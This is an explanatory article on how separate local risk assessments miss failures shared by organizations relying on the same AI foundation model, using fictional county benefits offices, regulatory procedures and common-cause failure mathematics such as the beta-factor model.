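# How organizations' separate AI risk assessments miss failures they share

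## What an AI risk assessment is, and what it means for failures to be independent

An AI risk assessment is an organization's judgment of what could go wrong when it uses an AI system, how likely that is, how much harm would follow, and whether the organization can accept the risk. Companies and public agencies often make one before they deploy a new system. It usually covers a single workflow, such as triage at a hospital or claims processing at an insurer. An assessment that one organization makes of its own workflow is a local assessment.

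The AI systems themselves are less specific to each organization. Many run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose AI model that many products and organizations build on, and only a few companies supply the popular ones. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a report on how insurers could cover AI, puts the share of deployments that depend on three providers at over 80%. A monoculture arises when many decision makers rely on the same or very similar models. The term comes from farming, where one blight can destroy every field sown with the same crop.

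### One hundred benefits offices

Suppose 100 county benefits offices each adopt a language model, an AI system that takes in text and produces text, to pre-sort claims for food assistance. The model might label one claim as apparently complete and eligible, another as missing a document, and a third as probably over the income limit. Each office does its own risk assessment and finds a 1% chance of a serious failure in any given month.

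The offices and the 1% are fictional, but the setting is ordinary enough. Counties run the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food benefit, in ten states with about 30% of its recipients, according to CLASP's *Ten Degrees of Decentralization* (2018). In North Carolina, exactly 100 local agencies deliver benefits, according to the NC Department of Health and Human Services' *General Information*.

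Michigan's health department already uses a tool that runs on Vertex AI, a Google platform, to read SNAP cases and flag discrepancies before benefits are paid, as States Newsroom reported in *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). A federal law makes states pay part of the benefits according to their rate of payment errors, and Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026) describes states spending millions of dollars on untested systems in response. Code for America (2026), a civic technology nonprofit, announced that it would build SNAP tools for caseworkers on Anthropic's model Claude, with the aim that states and counties could reuse them. If 100 offices adopt the same tool because it is decent and has a respected sponsor, they could all end up relying on the same model.

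An office like this pays for access to a model, directly or through a software vendor, rather than training its own. It adds written instructions (the prompt) that set out the categories, the income rules and what to do with a doubtful case. It also supplies local data, which consists of the claim, the county's records and the policy manual. Connecting software passes documents to the model and returns the answers to the case system. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, call this software scaffolding, and include in it the parts that give a model access to tools and keep track of earlier steps. A caseworker then checks the result. The office's deployment is this whole arrangement, including the model, instructions, data, tools and checks.

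Of those parts, the claims and the staff belong to the county. The model comes from outside, and the instructions and software may well too. ExecutiveBiz's *Nava Labs Releases Open-Source AI Toolkit to Support Public Benefits Caseworkers* describes a free package with a policy chatbot, a document reader and a form filler, which any agency can use. Two deployments can look quite different to the people who work with them even when the model, instructions and software are nearly identical.

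Officials tend to stress the human check. Michigan's department told States Newsroom that eligibility staff remain responsible for every decision. Michele Gilman, a law professor who represents benefit recipients, agreed that human review matters but said reviewers must know the system's limits well enough not to defer to it too much. A caseworker who opens a claim already labeled "probably over income" sees that judgment before reviewing the claim.

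### How one office judges its risk

ISO 31000, the international standard for risk management, divides risk assessment into identification, analysis and evaluation. Reid and colleagues describe identification as asking what could happen, analysis as asking what one can measure about its impact and likelihood, and evaluation as asking whether the risk is acceptable or needs treatment. They also distinguish a failure mode, which is a specific way a system can fail, from a risk, which is the failure mode together with its probability and consequences.

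Payroll companies often print a year-to-date total next to the current wage on a pay stub. In one possible serious failure, the model mistakes that total for the monthly wage and puts eligible working families in the "over income" pile. Busy caseworkers accept the sorting, and several hundred households lose their food money before anybody notices.

The office next needs to estimate how likely a serious failure is. It can run the system on old claims, pilot it for some weeks and ask the vendor for test results, but the final number will involve a good deal of judgment because no pilot runs long enough to measure the rate of rare failures. If the chance is 1% a month, an office waits 100 months on average, or more than eight years, for its first serious failure.

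A risk assessment also considers how severe a failure would be. In *Framing Risk* (2023), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) treats risk as a combination of an event's probability and the magnitude of its consequences, so an unlikely failure can still be a large risk. The consequences are serious in benefits work, where people who wrongly lose benefits can go months without compensation, as Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026) reports. Michigan introduced MiDAS, an automated system for unemployment cases, in 2013, and in the system's first two years the state charged more than 40,000 people with misrepresentation. The state's auditor general later reviewed 22,000 cases marked as fraud and found that 93% involved no fraud.

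The choice of which failures to list matters as much as the numbers assigned to them. States Newsroom cites the Brookings Institution's observation that the federal payment error rate does not count wrongly rejected applicants. An office that copied its list from the federal measure would leave out the pay-stub failure.

Finally, the office compares the risk with its tolerance, which NIST defines as its readiness to bear the risk to achieve its objectives. NIST does not prescribe a level. A county might accept one serious failure in eight years to get food money to people a week sooner. Or it might first add a safeguard, such as a second reader for every rejection, and then judge the residual risk, which is the risk that remains. If the office finds the risk acceptable, a manager signs off on it.

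This procedure is not careless, and in this example the 1% figure is correct in all 100 counties. Better measurement would fix wrong figures, but the problem is harder when the figures are right.

### Independent failures, common-mode failures and cascades

Two failures are independent if learning that one has happened does not change the probability of the other. If A is a serious failure in one county this month and B is a serious failure in another, independence means that P(B | A), the probability of B given A, equals P(B). The probability of both is then P(A) × P(B). Under ISO 26262, the safety standard for electronics in cars, failures are dependent if the probability that they happen together or one after another is not the simple product of their individual probabilities, according to the glossary in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*.

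Two failures are independent if knowing that one happened doesn't help you predict the other. A flat tire in Ohio and a burst pipe in Oregon are independent. The same would be true if one county loaded last year's income limits into its AI system's reference files and a clerk in another county accidentally switched off the step that sends rejections to a second reader.

Independent failures can happen in the same month by chance, and failures can be dependent even if the offices have no contact with each other. Suppose County A's system starts rejecting eligible families and nobody knows why. County B runs the same model, so the news is evidence about its system too, and its staff should now think a failure of their own is more likely.

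A common-mode failure is the failure of several deployments from one shared cause. In nuclear safety, the US *Reactor Safety Study* used the term in 1975 for multiple failures that result from a single initiating cause, which makes a joint failure more likely. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2018 report, *Basis for the Treatment of Potential Common-Cause Failure*, quotes that definition and uses the newer term "common-cause failure" for much the same thing. The cause can be a shared property, process or environment, or an outside event. For example, a power cut at night stops every plug-in alarm clock on a street, even though no clock is defective.

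Reid and colleagues give an AI example, a fraud detection system like one a bank might use. It has five specialized agents (AI programs that each handle one part of the job), all variants of one base model. Fraudsters find a phrasing that the base model consistently misclassifies, so all five agents miss the fraud. The system reports high confidence because all five agree, even though together they provide closer to one check than five.

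The nuclear engineers point out that the factors behind common-mode failures, such as a poor maintenance process, belong to the environment around the components and are not intrinsic to the components themselves. The NRC reports that plant operators have often tried to rule out a shared cause by testing the backup equipment after a failure, but it does not accept a working backup as proof that there is no shared cause. In the same way, if County B reruns its tests after County A's failure and everything passes, the result offers little reassurance when the test set contains no pay stubs of the troublesome kind.

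A cascade is a failure that spreads because one system's failure causes another's, as when a driver brakes too late and pushes the car in front into the next one. ISO 26262 has a narrower version, limited to parts of the same vehicle system, which Ansys' *ISO 26262 Definitions* lists separately from common-cause failure. In an AI example from Reid and colleagues, a manufacturer's forecasting agent misreads a chart and takes 10.5K units for 105K. The purchasing agent then orders materials for 105,000 units, the planning agent rearranges the factory, and the logistics agent books trucks and warehouses. Only the forecasting agent misreads anything, and the others do their jobs using its wrong number.

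The two mechanisms need different remedies. Somebody can stop a cascade by checking the link, for example by comparing the forecast with last year's sales before the order goes out. County A and County B have no link between them to check. Nagaraj and Lee (2026), in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, get the same result from a mathematical model of many AI agents that share a foundation model. Dividing the agents into separate segments helps against contagion but does not reduce the risk from their common exposure. Their numbers are illustrative, so the result does not show how large the problem is.

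Ordinary language blurs the distinction between a shared fault and a cascade. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that faults in a widely used model can "propagate" across all the applications that depend on it. The fault is already in each application, so nothing needs to travel between them, although "propagate" suggests a cascade. A shared fault can also cause a cascade. If 100 offices wrongly reject families in the same week, the appeals may overwhelm a single state hearings unit and delay even people whose claims didn't involve a language model.

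### What it can mean to fail together

Failures in deployments that share a model can coincide in at least three ways, and an office can be protected against one of them but not the others.

They can give **the same wrong answer on the same input**, as in the pay-stub error. The fault can go unnoticed for a year, then appear in each county at a different time, when a local employer changes its payroll software. *Towards foundation models for insurance risk modelling* (2026) gives the example of a language model that mistakes threatened legal action for litigation already filed, an error that enters several insurers' calculations together. The same paper cautions that a shared error need not have equal consequences, since insurers differ in their data, their further training of the model and their later calculations. Counties differ too, and one of them may have that second reader. Models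 from different suppliers can also make the same mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that they pick identical wrong answers more often than chance would predict.

They can **change behavior at the same time**, typically because the provider has replaced the model with a newer version. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) describes an update that introduces false output on one class of prompts and affects every user of the model at once. The new behavior need not be wrong to cause problems. If the new version is more cautious and marks twice as many claims as lacking a document, each marking may be defensible, yet every county's backlog grows in the same week. Repairs also reach every county at once, which is a real advantage of sharing a model. But after an update, the tests in each county's file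 still describe the old version, and Reid and colleagues advise retesting any agent after a software update.

They can also **lose service at the same time**, because of an outage or because the provider or a regulator withdraws the model. The model then gives no answers rather than wrong ones, so staff notice at once. The harm depends largely on whether the office still has enough people who can sort claims by hand.

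A precaution against one of these failures may do little against another. A county that stays on a snapshot, a fixed and dated version of the model, avoids sudden changes but keeps every wrong answer the snapshot produces. A second vendor helps in an outage, unless its product runs on the same model.

Suppose each office's 1% risk of a serious failure in a given month comes from its own data and staff. Now suppose the risk comes instead from the shared model, which has a 1% chance each month of causing all 100 offices to fail together. Each office's assessment would be the same in both cases, and correct. The cases are very different for the state, though, because it can lend caseworkers from a neighboring county when one office fails. Nagaraj and Lee describe financial stability as resting on a similar premise, that the rest of the system absorbs the shock when one institution errs. When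 all 100 offices fail together, no neighboring county has caseworkers to lend.

The state is concerned with the aggregate risk, which is the risk from all the deployments together, including the chance that many fail at once. In the extreme case just described, all 100 offices can be correct about their own risk while everyone badly misjudges the aggregate. Real offices share a model but not their data or staff, so they fall somewhere between the two situations, and no one can tell where from a single office's 1% figure.

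## Where independence enters the assessment

A written assessment procedure can treat failures at other organizations in four ways. It can state that they are independent of the organization's own failures, leave them out, cover shared causes only among the organization's own systems, or also cover causes shared with other organizations.

None of six major official procedures in the United States, the EU and Canada states that AI systems fail independently. Three leave out failures at other organizations. US bank regulators cover shared causes of failure within a single bank, and only the EU's rules for financial firms and NIST's guidance on generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content) cover those beyond the organization. The US documents use "independent" to describe reviewers and evaluators who had no part in building a system, not to describe how systems fail.

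### Assessments that leave out failures elsewhere

US federal agencies get their rules on AI from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which is part of the White House. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), better known by its number, M-25-21, requires an impact assessment before an agency deploys "high-impact" AI. This means AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a significant effect on such things as civil rights, safety, or access to housing, credit and government services. Decisions about who gets or keeps a federal benefit are presumptively high-impact. The memorandum does not bind counties, but its list of contents shows what federal officials expect from a careful assessment. An agency has to cover at least seven items:

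- the purpose of the AI and its expected benefit, compared with the existing process
- the quality of the data and the model's fitness for the purpose
- potential impacts on the public's privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, with any plans to reduce harm
- a schedule for reassessment, including after significant modifications
- direct costs and expected savings
- the results of a review by somebody in the agency who did not help develop the system
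- the signature of the person who accepts the risk

None of the seven required items covers other agencies that run the same model. The memorandum also lists factors that can create or worsen risk, from inaccurate output to deliberate manipulation, and omits reliance on a shared model. Since the seven items are a minimum, an agency could still discuss shared failures under potential impacts, but it doesn't have to.

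Other parts of the memorandum probably lead agencies toward the same models. Agencies must reuse existing models, code and assessments of AI performance, and must share custom-developed models across government unless an exception applies. The reasonable aim is to avoid paying twice for the same thing. OMB also wants agencies to have competing vendors and contracts that prevent lock-in, so it is not steering them all to a single supplier.

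The memorandum assigns the decision about risk to trained officials "at the lowest appropriate level", preferably those accountable for the outcome of the particular use. Someone who runs a claims program is well placed to judge how a wrong rejection affects a claimant. But that person will rarely know which other agencies use the same model, and is not responsible for judging what would happen if nine of them failed in the same week.

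Officials higher up may have the information. Most agencies send OMB an inventory of their AI uses every year, and a council of chief AI officers coordinates AI use across government. If the inventories name the underlying models, somebody could search them for overlaps, but the memorandum doesn't assign anyone that task.

This focus on individual uses continued under a new president. M-25-21 replaced a Biden administration memorandum from March 2024, and Friedler and Selbst (2025), in *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, find that it keeps much of the earlier structure and substance, including the rule that agencies must meet the minimum practices or stop using the AI. They argue that such memoranda have to be specific enough for agencies to follow and general enough to fit everything from detecting invasive bullfrogs to assessing veterans' risk of suicide. Those two systems share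 little beyond having a purpose, some data and somebody responsible, so it isn't surprising that the requirements are about those things.

The EU's AI Act has a similar procedure in Article 27, the fundamental rights impact assessment. It applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. Before first using a high-risk system, they have to describe:

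- the process in which they will use it
- how long and how often they will use it
- which groups of people it is likely to affect
- the specific harms those people could suffer
- the arrangements for human oversight
- what they will do if the harms occur

Again, nothing on the list concerns other users of the same system. Article 27 also exempts AI that helps run critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply, where simultaneous failures could be especially harmful. Elsewhere, the Act does address the reach of widely used models, but it requires the companies that provide the most capable general-purpose models to assess systemic risks at EU level.

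Organizations do not have to comply with Article 27 yet. On July 24, 2026, the EU published a regulation amending the Act, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The final text from the Council of the EU (2026) moves the start of these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the assessment survived pressure to weaken or remove it. EDRi worries that organizations may still refer to their data protection assessments, and that this could become a shortcut that narrows the whole exercise to data protection. That would leave even less room to consider shared failures.

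Canadian federal departments fill in the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire about the project, the system, the algorithm, the decision, its impact and the data. The answers produce a score, which safeguards can lower, and an impact level from I to IV. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, such as more human involvement in decisions. If two departments use the same model, each scores its own system, and neither score goes up because the other department uses that model too.

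### Shared causes inside one organization

US bank regulators have had joint guidance on faulty models since 2011. The current version, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), or SR 26-2, comes close to describing a common-mode failure. It advises banks to assess the risk from their models "both individually and in aggregate". Aggregate risk includes dependencies among models, shared assumptions, data or methods, and anything else that could harm several models' output at once.

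Suppose a bank uses one house-price forecast to approve mortgages, set its reserves and test how it would cope with a recession. If the forecast is too high, all three calculations will be wrong, and a bank that followed the guidance would look for this. But the guidance uses "aggregate" to cover only the models in one bank, not deployments in many organizations. If forty banks bought the same forecast from one vendor, the guidance would give none of them a reason to ask about the others. The regulators advise banks to understand vendor products, validate them and monitor their accuracy, even though the vendor may withhold the code and data. They also point out that a similar model may present different risks at two banks, but both banks can still be wrong at the same time.

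Small exposures can also add up across banks to a total that no single bank's assessment shows. A bank judges a model's importance partly by its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio the model affects, and may do little more than monitor a model it considers immaterial. The guidance is mainly for banks with over $30 billion in assets. These limits spare small banks a lot of work, but if 500 small banks bought the same credit model, each could correctly rate it as minor even though the total lending that depends on it could be very large.

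The guidance does not cover language models. A footnote excludes generative AI and agentic AI (AI that carries out tasks with some autonomy) because they are new and changing quickly, and leaves banks to choose suitable controls under their general risk management. The guidance applies to other kinds of AI, but only as advice, since regulators will not criticize a bank just for departing from it. In *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency announced that it and the two regulators that issued the guidance with it, the Federal Reserve and one other, planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic AI.

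The EU has a more direct test in its Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied to banks, insurers and other financial firms since January 2025. Before a firm signs a contract for technology that supports a critical or important function, it has to consider whether the provider would be hard to replace and whether it already has several such contracts with the same provider or closely connected ones. This would catch an insurer that ran its claims, fraud and customer service systems on one company's model, but not ten insurers that each had one contract with that company, because each insurer counts only its own contracts.

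### Questions about other organizations

DORA requires financial firms to keep registers of their technology contracts, and the EU's three financial supervisory authorities decide which providers are critical. The authorities consider how many firms rely on a provider, how important those firms are, and how a large failure at the provider would affect the financial system. Of the six procedures, only this one requires anyone to find out which organizations depend on the same supplier. It covers only finance, so it would not help benefits offices.

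The generative AI volume of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (AI 600-1, 2024) takes a different approach. This voluntary guidance for any organization distinguishes risks from a single model or system, risks from a particular use, and risks at the "ecosystem level", beyond any one organization. Its main example of an ecosystem risk is monoculture, which it links to correlated failures in settings such as employment and lending. It also describes foundation models as possible single points of failure for the systems built on them.

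The volume then gives more than 30 pages of suggested actions, and only one of them names monoculture. That action is to keep an up-to-date hierarchy of risks, "potentially including" special risk levels for issues such as monoculture and model collapse (the deterioration of a model trained too heavily on AI-generated data). A county could use this to put a very widely used model in a higher risk category and demand stronger safeguards for it. But the action doesn't cover how the county would learn who else uses the model, or how much higher the category should be.

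A few other suggestions would help with shared failures, though they have a different purpose. One is to record each AI system's underlying foundation model and version in the organization's inventory, which counties would need to compare with each other. Others are to identify fallbacks for third-party systems and to rehearse the response to a third party's failure.

NIST admits that ecosystem risks are difficult to estimate precisely with current measurement methods. The working group behind the volume also focused on governance, pre-deployment testing, content provenance, and incident disclosure. The thin treatment of monoculture may just reflect those priorities.

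### An omission is not always a false assumption

It would be easy to conclude that most local assessments must be wrong, since they leave out something important. But correlation with other offices does not change an office's own probability of failure. Let A and B again be serious failures in County A and County B this month, each with a probability of 1%. Then

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

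If the failures are independent, P(A | B) and P(A | not B) are both 1%, and so is P(A). If the counties always fail together, P(A | B) is 100% and P(A | not B) is zero, which again makes P(A) 1%. If County A has a 30% chance of failing when County B fails, its chance in months when County B doesn't fail must be about 0.7%, and P(A) is still 1%. A stronger correlation makes County A's failures coincide more often with County B's without changing how often County A fails.

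An office that writes "1% a month" without mentioning other offices has left something out, but it has not necessarily made an error. It makes a false assumption only if part of its assessment depends on other organizations' failures being independent of its own. To check, the office can imagine learning that all 99 other offices run the same model. If it would not need to change any figure or plan in its assessment, it has only left something out. The state still needs to know the aggregate risk, but the office was not trying to estimate it.

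In practice, the office would probably need to change something, because its estimate of how bad a failure would be often depends on help from other organizations.

### Where silence makes the local answer wrong

Suppose a failure in County A wrongly stops food money for 300 households. If the neighboring county can lend caseworkers, the families get their money back after two weeks, for a total of 600 household-weeks without benefits. If the neighbor's system has failed too, it needs its caseworkers at home, and recovery takes ten weeks, or 3,000 household-weeks. Let q be the probability that the neighbor has failed, given that County A has. The expected harm from a failure in County A is then

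(1 − q) × 600 + q × 3,000.

If the counties fail independently, q is the neighbor's ordinary 1% and the expected harm is 624 household-weeks. If q is 30%, the expected harm rises to 1,320. If the counties always fail together, it is 3,000, nearly five times the figure under independence. County A's probability of failure is 1% in all three cases. The numbers are invented, but an office that relies on its neighbor without considering q has in effect assumed that q is small.

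**Backups.** NIST advises organizations to test their fallbacks, which may include processing by hand. OMB requires agencies to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and, where appropriate, a chance to appeal. If an office tests its backup plan by borrowing six caseworkers from a neighboring county, and they clear the backlog within days, the test shows only that they are available when nobody else needs them. The same limit applies to hearings officers and temporary staff with benefits experience, and commercial backup services can run short when many customers switch to them at once.

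**Support from the provider.** NIST also suggests contract terms on the provider's response times and the availability of critical support. Suppose the provider's staff can help ten offices a day trace which claims the model sorted wrongly. An office that fails alone gets help the same day. If all 100 fail together, some wait until the tenth day. A contract may entitle them to compensation for the delay, but it doesn't give the provider more staff, and a small vendor may be unable to compensate 100 customers at once.

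A shared failure can also be easier to recover from. A provider will probably treat a fault in 100 counties as more urgent than a fault in one, and a single repair may fix the model everywhere. Counties can share what they find and may notice the fault sooner. If fixing the model is most of the work, a shared failure might do each county less harm than a failure in that county alone. In the pay-stub example, however, much of the work remains after the repair, because somebody still has to find the rejected families and restore their benefits case by case. An office therefore needs to know which parts of its recovery plan depend on people other offices will also be calling.

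If a partner fails at the same time as the benefits office, the harm can be worse, as when a food bank's AI system turns away the families who have just lost their benefits. The partner's failure can also change the office's probability of failure if the office relies on the partner to catch its mistakes. Suppose the office's model wrongly rejects a batch of families in 5% of months, and the state checks every rejection before benefits stop. In tests, the state's check missed one bad batch in five. The office multiplies 5% by 20% and gets a 1% chance of a serious failure.

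Now suppose the state's checking tool runs on the same foundation model and misreads the same pay stubs, so that it misses four bad batches in five. The chance of a serious failure is then 5% × 80%, or 4%. The office needed the probability that the check fails when the office's own model has made this kind of mistake, but it used a figure from tests on other mistakes. This is consistent with the earlier result about County A and County B, because a failure in County B plays no part in producing a failure in County A, whereas the state's check is part of the office's own protection. A bank that followed the Federal Reserve's advice would look for such a dependency between two of its own models, but the county doesn't own the state's tool and may not list it in its inventory.

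An office that cannot measure a rare failure may look at whether other organizations have experienced it. Official procedures encourage this. OMB tells agencies to reuse assessments of AI performance, and NIST suggests that organizations estimate likelihood partly from past uses in similar contexts and from public incident reports. Article 27 lets an organization rely on earlier assessments of similar cases, including the provider's. Reuse saves work, and other organizations' experience is often better evidence than a short local pilot.

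It is a mistake to count each clean record as separate evidence. Suppose 99 counties have each run the system for a year without a serious failure, and County A treats this as 99 years of safe operation. That is roughly fair for failures with local causes, such as a clerk loading the wrong income limits, but it may greatly overstate the evidence against faults in the shared model. A fault that no payroll company has yet triggered stays hidden in all 99 counties for the same reason. A single clean year would also be weak evidence, because a system with a 1% chance of failure each month has about an 89% chance of getting through a year without one.

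If the office doesn't account for correlation here, its estimate of its own likelihood of failure can be wrong, even though correlation doesn't change the likelihood itself. The size of the error depends on the kind of fault, and the arithmetic for pooled records belongs with the other effects of correlation across 100 offices. The 99 counties give the model a wider range of claims than any one county could, so their records are worth more than one year of experience, though probably much less than 99 years.

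## What correlation changes when 100 organizations use the same model

If each of the 100 benefits offices has a 1% chance of a serious failure in a given month, the state should expect one failure a month on average, because 100 × 1% = 1. This average is the same even if the failures depend on each other, because averages still add. Correlation changes how the failures are spread over time. The same average can come from isolated failures scattered across many months, or from long periods with no failures and then a month in which many offices fail.

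### The same average with a different worst month

Suppose first that the offices fail independently. The probability that exactly k of them fail in a month is then

P(k) = C(100, k) × 0.01^k × 0.99^(100 − k),

where C(100, k) is the number of ways to pick k offices out of 100. This gives no failures in about 37% of months, one failure in another 37%, and two in 18%. The chance of 10 or more is about 8 in 100 million, so a month like that would come around once in roughly a million years. If the state kept enough spare caseworkers to help five offices at once, it would run short about once in 150 years.

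Now suppose a tenth of each office's risk comes from a cause they all share. Local causes, such as a clerk loading the wrong income limits, give each office a 0.9% chance of failure each month. A fault in the shared model adds 0.1%, and when it occurs, all 100 offices fail in the same month. Each office's risk is still 1%, and the expected number of failures is still about 1 (0.9 from local causes and 0.1 from the shared one). But the chance that all 100 fail together is now 1 in 1,000 each month, or once in 83 years on average.

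| | Independent failures | A tenth of the risk is shared | All of the risk is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected failures a month | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Months with no failures | 37% | 40% | 99% |
| Chance of 10 or more failures | 8 in 100 million | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance that all 100 fail | 1 in 10^200 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Standard deviation | 1.0 | 3.3 | 9.9 |

When the organizations share a tenth of their risk, a month with 10 or more failures becomes about 13,000 times as likely. Failure-free months also become slightly more common. An official who judged the system by its monthly failure totals would probably be pleased with it, and there is an 89% chance that the shared cause would not occur in ten years.

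### The variance and the effective number of offices

The failure correlation, ρ, measures how far two offices' failures coincide. If both offices have the same probability of failure p, then

P(both fail) = p² + ρp(1 − p).

When a tenth of the risk is shared, two given offices fail together in about 0.108% of months, compared with 0.01% if their failures were independent. That makes ρ about 0.099. If County B fails, County A has about an 11% chance of failing in the same month, instead of 1%. In the earlier recovery example, where County A hoped to borrow County B's caseworkers, this would raise the expected harm from a County A failure from 624 household-weeks without benefits to about 860.

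A correlation of 0.1 sounds small, but it has a large effect on 100 offices because there are so many pairs of them. The variance of the total (the average squared distance from its mean) is the sum of each office's own variance, p(1 − p), and a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for every ordered pair of offices. There are N offices and N(N − 1) ordered pairs, so

variance = Np(1 − p)(1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With 100 offices, the sum has 100 variances and 9,900 covariances. In the example, the last factor in the formula is about 10.8, which raises the variance from 0.99 to 10.7 and the standard deviation from 1.0 to 3.3.

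Survey statisticians call that factor the design effect. They needed it because ten interviews in one village tell a pollster less about a country than ten interviews in ten villages. If you divide the number of offices by the design effect, you get the effective number:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) derives the effective number by calculating how many independent reviewers would have an average error rate that varies as much as that of the correlated ones. For the benefits offices, the effective number is about 9. Adding more offices barely raises it, because it can never exceed 1/ρ, a ceiling that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives for panels of AI judges. With ρ at 0.1, 1,000 offices have an effective number of 9.9. Real correlations can be much higher than 0.1. *Nine Judges, Two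 Effective Votes* (2026) reports that a panel of nine judges drawn from seven model families had an effective number of two.

The effective number is easy to overinterpret because it describes only the variance. Suppose that in one month out of 11, on average, a difficult batch of claims arrives across the state and gives every office an 11% chance of failure, and that no office fails in the other months. Each office's overall risk is again 1%, and ρ is again about 0.1. But 10 or more offices now fail in about 6% of months, and all 100 practically never fail together. Even if the state knew p and ρ exactly, it would not know whether to prepare for a dozen failures every year or so or for 100 failures once in a lifetime.

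In either case, adding more offices cannot average the problem away. Nagaraj and Lee prove a version of this for AI agents that share a foundation model, using expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. As the number of agents grows, expected shortfall does not drop below a floor set by the shared model. In the benefits example with a tenth of the risk shared and a very large number of offices, about 11% of the offices would fail on average in the worst 1% of months. If the failures were independent, that figure would shrink toward 1% as the number of offices grew.

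### The beta-factor model

Nuclear engineers faced this problem long before organizations shared language models. A reactor has backup pumps and generators so that one failure doesn't matter, and engineers justify the backups by multiplying their probabilities of failure. Zio (2025) gives an example in lecture slides where this calculation is badly wrong. Suppose each component fails with probability 0.2, and the whole system's failure probability must be below 1 in 10 billion. Fifteen components in parallel seem to be enough, since 0.2^15 is about 0.3 in 10 billion. But if all fifteen run off one power supply that fails with probability 1 in 100,000, the system's failure probability is at least that high, about 300,000 times the calculated figure.

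The power supply at least appears on the plant's drawings. For shared causes that nobody has identified, engineers often use the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. According to Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, it is perhaps the most common approach across industries. The model splits a component's failure rate λ into two parts:

λ = (1 − β)λ + βλ.

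The first part covers independent failures, and the second covers failures from a common cause, meaning one that disables every component in the group. β is the share of a component's failures that have a common cause, or equivalently the probability that a given failure has one. The benefits example is a beta-factor model with β = 0.1.

Ghanem and Al-Bander apply the model to AI, in their case to an AI auditor that shares components with the system it audits. Each shared component (the model, the tools, the hosting and so on) has its own chance of causing a joint failure. Let γ be the probability that at least one of them does so and q the probability of failure from other causes. Then

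β = γ/p and ρ = γ(1 − q) / (γ + (1 − γ)q).

For rare failures, β and ρ are almost equal, which is why a β of 0.1 gave a ρ of 0.099. They differ more when failures are common. At a failure probability of 50%, a β of 0.1 gives a ρ of only about 0.05, so a correlation measured on a hard test, where models often err, doesn't apply directly to a rare disaster.

The formula also shows what an organization gains by replacing one shared component. Suppose the 0.1% shared risk in the benefits offices consists of 0.05% from the model, 0.03% from common instructions and 0.02% from the connecting software. If each county switched to a different, equally reliable model, about half of the shared risk would remain. That estimate is optimistic because, as Ghanem and Al-Bander point out, the formula assumes that systems with no shared components fail independently, but some inputs are hard for every system.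 Two models with nothing in common might both misread a badly laid out pay stub.

### Where β comes from

Engineers set β from expert judgment, checklists, or data. Rausand and Lundteigen describe a checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987, in which an engineer grades a system from *a* (worst) to *e* (best) on eight factors, such as how similar the components are, how well they are separated, and how well the staff are trained. Each grade has a score, and dividing the sum of the scores by 50,000 gives a β between about 0.001 and 0.3. *Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022) adapts this method to software in the digital controls of nuclear plants because it is simple and more structured than judgment alone.

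Another checklist, in the international safety standard IEC 61508, has 37 yes-or-no questions and gives values of β from 0.5% to 10%. Rausand and Lundteigen list complaints that many questions are ambiguous even to the designers, that the scores seem somewhat arbitrary, and that one or two improvements may leave β unchanged.

Neither checklist was built for 100 offices that run the same model, and their upper limits may be too low for that case. Ghanem and Al-Bander assume, without measuring it, a β of 0.9 for an AI auditor from the same model family as the system it audits. If each benefits office's risk is fixed at 1% a month, β determines how often all 100 fail together: about once in 830 years at a β of 0.01, 83 years at 0.1, 28 years at 0.3, and 9 years at 0.9.

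The nuclear industry has collected data on common-cause failures for decades. *Common-Cause Failure Parameter Estimates with Causal Alpha Factor Model* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports counts from a US database that add up to 405 common-cause events between 1997 and 2020. Only 69 were "complete", which in this field normally means that every component in the group failed. The beta-factor model treats every common-cause event as complete, so it tends to exaggerate the danger in large groups. It works reasonably well for two to four backup pumps but is much cruder for 100 counties, one of which may have a second reader who catches the pay-stub error.

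More flexible models exist. In the binomial failure rate model of 1977, a shock can give each component a chance of failing without disabling all of them, much like the difficult batch of claims. The alpha-factor model, which US nuclear regulators use, goes further and estimates a separate probability for each possible number of simultaneous failures:

α_k = (failure events that disabled exactly k components) / (all failure events).

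For one class of motor-driven pumps, Ma and colleagues give a general value of about 1% for two pumps failing together, and about 3.5% when the cause is environmental. This approach avoids the all-or-nothing assumption but needs more data, since a group of 100 offices has 100 such numbers to estimate. Even the nuclear industry is running short of data for these estimates, because common-cause events fell from about 33 a year in 1997–2001 to about 3 a year in 2017–2020.

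Borrowing a value from a different setting is also risky. The nuclear data describe components within a single reactor unit, but some analysts have used them for equipment in neighboring units on the same site. Ma and colleagues report a concern that this makes the results too pessimistic, because equipment in different units probably has less in common. The NRC has also warned that uncertainties in common-cause modeling could lead to overestimates in some cases. A β measured on three AI systems inside one bank could be too high for 100 counties with different staff and data, or too low if the bank had deliberately bought from three suppliers and the counties had not.

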